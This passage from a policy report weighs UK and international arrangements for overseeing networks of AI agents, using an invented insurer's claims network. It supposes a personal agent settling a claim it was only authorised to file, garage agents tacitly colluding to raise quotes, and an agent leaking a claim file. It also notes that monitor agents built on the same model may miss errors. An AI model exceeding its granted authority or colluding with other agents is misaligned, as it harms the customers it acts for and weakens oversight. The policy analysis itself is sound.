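A second option is to give each deployment a lead authority. Under the UK's Primary Authority scheme, a chain of shops can choose one local council to advise it on matters such as food hygiene. Other councils must consult that council before taking enforcement action against the chain, and it can block action that contradicts its advice. At its best, this gives a business one consistent answer without merging hundreds of councils.

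A lead authority also needs a body that can overrule it. In 2020, Ireland's data protection authority began an enquiry into Meta's transfers of European users' data to the US. It did not propose a fine, but other countries' regulators objected, and the EU's data protection board ordered it to impose one. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. The process settled the regulators' disagreement but took almost three years.

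A standing forum such as the DRCF leaves every regulator's powers and accountability unchanged. It can take up a new subject without waiting for Parliament, and staff who already know one another can exchange evidence quickly. It works best when duties are duplicated or each regulator has only part of the information, and is less useful when two members disagree or none has the necessary power.

A single AI regulator could employ enough specialists to examine agents' software and logs, and could take on cases that belong to no sector, such as the flour loop. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, but financial and data protection authorities keep important roles under the EU AI Act. A single regulator would also face disputes about what counts as AI. An ordinary pricing program can raise quotes as easily as a language model can, and motorists would want help in both cases.

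In the last arrangement, an industry body or platform writes and applies the rules while a public authority supervises it. In 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to create and fund a body to write common technical standards for sharing account data and starting payments. That body runs a directory where banks can check whether a company asking for a customer's data has the right permissions. A similar body for repair quotes could suspend a faulty agent within minutes, and its contracts could bind garages that do not need a licence.

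But such a body may favour the companies that fund it, and it has no authority over outsiders. Public supervision can fail too. An independent investigation criticised the management of the open banking body in 2021, and the CMA then had to review its own oversight.

### Three failures in the insurer's network

Suppose the garages' agents settle on higher prices, and quotes for a new bumper rise by 15%. If the owners agreed to this, the CMA can fine them up to 10% of their turnover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* says the CMA is concerned about agents colluding even when the people behind them have no explicit agreement.

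If the agents merely adapted to one another, the garages have probably broken no law, but the CMA could still open a market investigation, where it needs to show only that some feature of the market harms competition. It could then order the makers of quoting products to stop using calendar data to set prices. This process is slow, since a preliminary market study can take a year and a full investigation another 18 months.

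In the second event, the insurer's negotiation agent sends a garage's agent an entire claim file instead of just the car's details. The garage's agent forwards the file to a parts supplier's agent, which copies it to a public web page. The Information Commission would normally act first. It can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases it can order an organisation to act within as little as 24 hours. It would first have to find out which of the three companies controls the page.

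In the third event, a policyholder allows a personal agent to file a claim but not to settle it. The agent settles anyway, accepting £1,400 for damage that will cost £2,300 to repair, and the insurer fails to check the agent's permissions. Under English law, people are usually bound by what a human agent agrees on their behalf if they authorised it or led the other side to believe they had. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that it is unsettled whether software counts as an agent in this legal sense. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes the application of UK consumer law to shopping agents as "uncertain and untested".

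The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* confirms that a business is responsible for its own agent's illegal acts, but that doesn't settle whether the policyholder is bound by her agent's promise. Her most practical remedy is to complain to the insurer, which normally has eight weeks to reply, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the insurer to pay. A driver hit by the insurer's policyholder generally can't use the ombudsman because that driver isn't the insurer's customer.

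The table compares who would act in each event. Apart from the eight-week limit and the statutory powers above, the times are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Garages' agents raise prices | Customer data leaks | Agent accepts a settlement without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulators | CMA; one to three years; fines if there was an agreement, otherwise ordered changes | Information Commission; days; binding orders and later fines | Ombudsman; months; compensation from the insurer |
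| Lead authority | FCA collects insurers' data in weeks; CMA then uses its own powers | Information Commission takes one report for everyone; days; same powers | FCA; weeks; can make the insurer review similar settlements |
| Standing forum | FCA and CMA compare evidence in weeks; CMA's powers and timetable stay the same | Members share facts in days; Information Commission acts | Shared form reveals a pattern in weeks; ombudsman decides the case |
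| Single AI regulator | New regulator; weeks, if the law lets it order changes to quoting software | New regulator stops the agents in days; Information Commission probably keeps its power to fine | New regulator makes the supplier fix the agent in weeks; ombudsman decides the case |
| Supervised industry rules | Scheme operator; same day; hides calendar data or suspends a product | Scheme operator; minutes; cuts off the agents but can't recover the data | Dispute panel; days; cancels the settlement if both sides accepted the rules |

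Industry rules are the fastest in all three events, but they are the easiest to abuse. Insurers pay the garages' quotes, so they want them to be low. If insurers controlled the scheme, they could suspend a product for producing high quotes and call this a malfunction. The CMA would therefore need to approve the grounds for suspension in advance and hear complaints from garages.

A lead authority and a forum would change less, because the same regulators would use the same powers. They would mainly save time at the start. This could still matter in a case that involves every regulator, such as fraud by a payment agent that misuses personal data on a streaming service. The law firm Ashurst gives this example and argues that the result would depend on how well the regulators coordinate.

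For the British insurer, a combination would probably work best. Scheme rules could contain the damage in the first few hours, the FCA could be the insurer's main contact, and the existing regulators could keep their powers over penalties and compensation. Parliament could also name someone to settle disagreements and require each regulator to reply to the FCA within a fixed time. This would be a much smaller change than creating a new regulator, but it would not help the bakery and the flour wholesaler, which have no equivalent of the FCA.

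### Three functions that no institution performs

Coordination between authorities can't supply a function that none of them has. Reid and colleagues identify three that are missing: a trusted issuer of agent identities, a procedure for halting and reversing agents' actions across platforms, and monitoring of whole populations of agents.

The technology for agent identities largely exists, but the issuer must also be an organisation that strangers trust. For British motor claims, the Motor Insurers' Bureau is a plausible candidate. Every motor insurer must belong to it, and its members pay a levy to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. It also runs the national database of insured vehicles. It could register the agents of insurers, garages and the larger suppliers of personal agents. Insurers could fund this through the levy, since they would save on fraud, and suppliers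 could pay a fee. A registry covering all industries would need a broader body, perhaps one that charges a small annual fee, as internet domain registries do.

Such an issuer would need a law that settles who pays when it vouches for a fraudster and how quickly it must withdraw a stolen identity. Garages would also need a right of appeal, because a garage that loses its identity could lose most of its insurance work. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an official register for services that verify facts about people, but the Act does not cover agents.

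The bureau's work on untraced drivers suggests that a levy on suppliers of agents could also compensate victims when nobody can find out whose agent caused a loss. The levy would need limits, because careful suppliers would otherwise pay for the careless ones.

Halting agents across platforms is more complicated than switching off one agent. Suppose the insurer's agent accepts a quote, the garage's agent reserves a slot, and a supplier's agent orders a part. Somebody first has to stop all three from making new commitments. The companies then have to undo the steps in reverse order by cancelling the part, releasing the slot and withdrawing the acceptance. If the supplier can't return the part, someone has to pay for it. Some steps, such as publishing a customer's address, can't be undone.

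The operator of an industry scheme could run this procedure for its members and pay for a duty team from their fees. Getting the operator to act in time is harder. Suppose halting a network for an hour costs £40,000 in lost business, while letting a real fault continue costs £500,000. If a halt would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault exceeds 40,000 / 500,000, or 8%. But if garages can sue the operator over false alarms and nobody can sue it for waiting, it will wait until it is nearly certain the fault is real.

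A law could protect an operator that halts agents in good faith under published criteria, and could set up a fund to compensate companies that lose money through a false alarm. Payments law already has a similar rule. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to three extra days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, though this would not cover an agent stuck in a loop with no sign of fraud.

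Monitoring whole populations of agents works better when companies pool their data. Suppose quotes for a bumper average £600, with a standard deviation of about £150. An insurer that receives 25 quotes in a week can expect its weekly average to vary by about 150 / √25 = £30 through chance, so it could easily overlook a 5% rise, which is also £30. If ten such insurers pool their quotes, the chance variation falls to 150 / √250, or about £9.50. The same rise is then more than three times as large as the variation and much easier to detect.

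The FCA could do this for insurers and the CMA for garages. Firms already pay fees to the FCA, but garages and most suppliers of agents do not, so either the government or a new levy would have to cover their share. The UK's AI Security Institute has relevant expertise but can't demand data from a garage. The DRCF reports that regulators are experimenting with their own agents to monitor compliance. These agents could compare far more quotes than a person could, but one built on the same model as the agents it watches might miss their mistakes.

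The law would also have to permit the monitoring. Regulators can usually demand information for an investigation, but to monitor continuously they would need a power to collect it routinely. The FCA commits a crime if it discloses confidential information from firms except through specific legal channels, and the CMA works under similar restrictions. Parliament could create a new channel for data about agents and limit it to facts such as the part, price, date and software version, so that insurers would not have to share drivers' names.

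### Coordination across borders

These powers mostly stop at the border. If a British garage's agent caused a leak of Irish drivers' data, the Irish authorities could question the Irish business but would probably need British help to examine the garage.

Mutual recognition means that two countries accept each other's tests or certificates. National accreditors already have international arrangements of this kind, so an Irish buyer is likely to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited British body. No such arrangement covers joint tests of connected agents. To create one, the two countries would have to agree on how to run the test, what counts as a pass, who may carry it out and when a change to an agent invalidates the result.

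Recognising each other's AI assessments would be difficult for the UK and the EU, because they don't regulate the same thing. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) contrasts the EU's risk categories with the UK's lighter approach of regulating AI in the context where people use it. An EU certificate might show that a product meets the AI Act, but the UK's FCA wants to know whether customers got a fair result. The 2020 trade agreement between the UK and the EU also contains no general mutual recognition of product assessments. Recognising each other's test data would be easier than recognising each other's conclusions, and would still save companies from repeating the tests.

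International standards can help because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. But few standards cover tests of connected agents or long delegation chains. For now, incident reporting may be a better place to start. Wilton Park recommends reducing the differences between countries' reporting rules, which would quickly benefit both companies and regulators. Like Healey, it suggests agreeing first on what the reports are for.

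The UK has also proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the UK would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It would cover human control of AI, incident disclosure and outside checks, among other subjects. The G20 can't make binding law, so a general promise of human control would have little effect on the insurer.

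G20 agreements have sometimes had more practical results. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders backed the company identifier that GLEIF now oversees. The Financial Stability Board set up GLEIF in 2014, and banks use the identifier largely because national laws require it in trade reports. The compact could similarly lead to a common agent identifier if it assigned the design to an existing body and governments agreed to require the identifier for certain transactions.

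In the US, the dispute is between the federal government and the states. A federal "floor" would set minimum duties and let states add more, whereas a "ceiling" would prevent states from going further. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants a floor, with binding standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. It cites the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act and warns Congress against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

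Supporters of a ceiling argue that a company can't sensibly run a different version of its agent in every state, and that a delay in one large state could cause delays nationwide. President Trump took this side in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation.

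The argument for a federal ceiling on state rules is strongest for technical formats. Agents in Ohio and Texas need to read the same identity document, and fifty state versions would not make anyone safer. The argument is weaker for testing and reporting duties, because a company can often meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere.

American insurance regulation is a compromise in which each state regulates insurers, but state regulators write model rules together through a national association. About half the states have adopted the association's 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A 1945 law protects state insurance rules from general federal laws unless Congress specifically legislates on insurance. If the invented insurer were American, it might therefore have to answer to state regulators even if Congress limited how strict state AI rules could be.

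### Several authorities or one central body

Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when several independent authorities govern the same domain. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American cities in 1961, when reformers wanted to merge overlapping local governments. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues later tested it by studying police forces. In and around Indianapolis, residents of neighbourhoods with small independent forces generally rated their police better than residents of similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force. But later work found that services such as crime laboratories benefited from being larger and shared.

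This evidence comes from a setting very different from AI agents, but the distinction is useful. An authority needs to understand insurance to judge whether an insurer treated a driver fairly, and medicine to judge a hospital's agent. Several authorities can also try different approaches and learn from one another. If one misunderstands a risk or becomes too close to the companies it regulates, the others may still notice the problem.

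A central body has an advantage over sector regulators when one fault can affect many industries. A hospital, a garage and a bank might all run agents on the same model, and their regulators could each spend weeks finding the same fault. Small regulators may not be able to hire anyone who can find it. Large suppliers could also tell each regulator that another one was responsible. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that agents expose gaps that sector-based regulation was never designed to address.

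A single regulator can still miss these connections, though. Britain merged several financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority around the turn of the century. The authority missed the weaknesses that led to the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock, and in 2013 the government split its work between the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. Departments within one regulator can also fail to share information, although their chief executive can order them to.

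A central body for AI agents makes much more sense for running shared services than for making every decision. Identity records, pooled monitoring and specialist testing all become more useful or cheaper when many authorities share them. The testing could include the joint test environments the Cooperative AI Foundation has called for. The FCA and other existing regulators could still decide on licences, fines and compensation. The DRCF might eventually host some of the shared services, but not with about 20 staff and no legal powers.

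This division would stop working if regulators issued conflicting orders during a fast-moving failure. One might tell a supplier to switch off a model immediately, while another told hospitals to keep using it until they had a replacement. Somebody would then need the legal power to choose between the orders within hours. The DRCF can't direct its members, so Parliament would have to give that power to the forum or another body.
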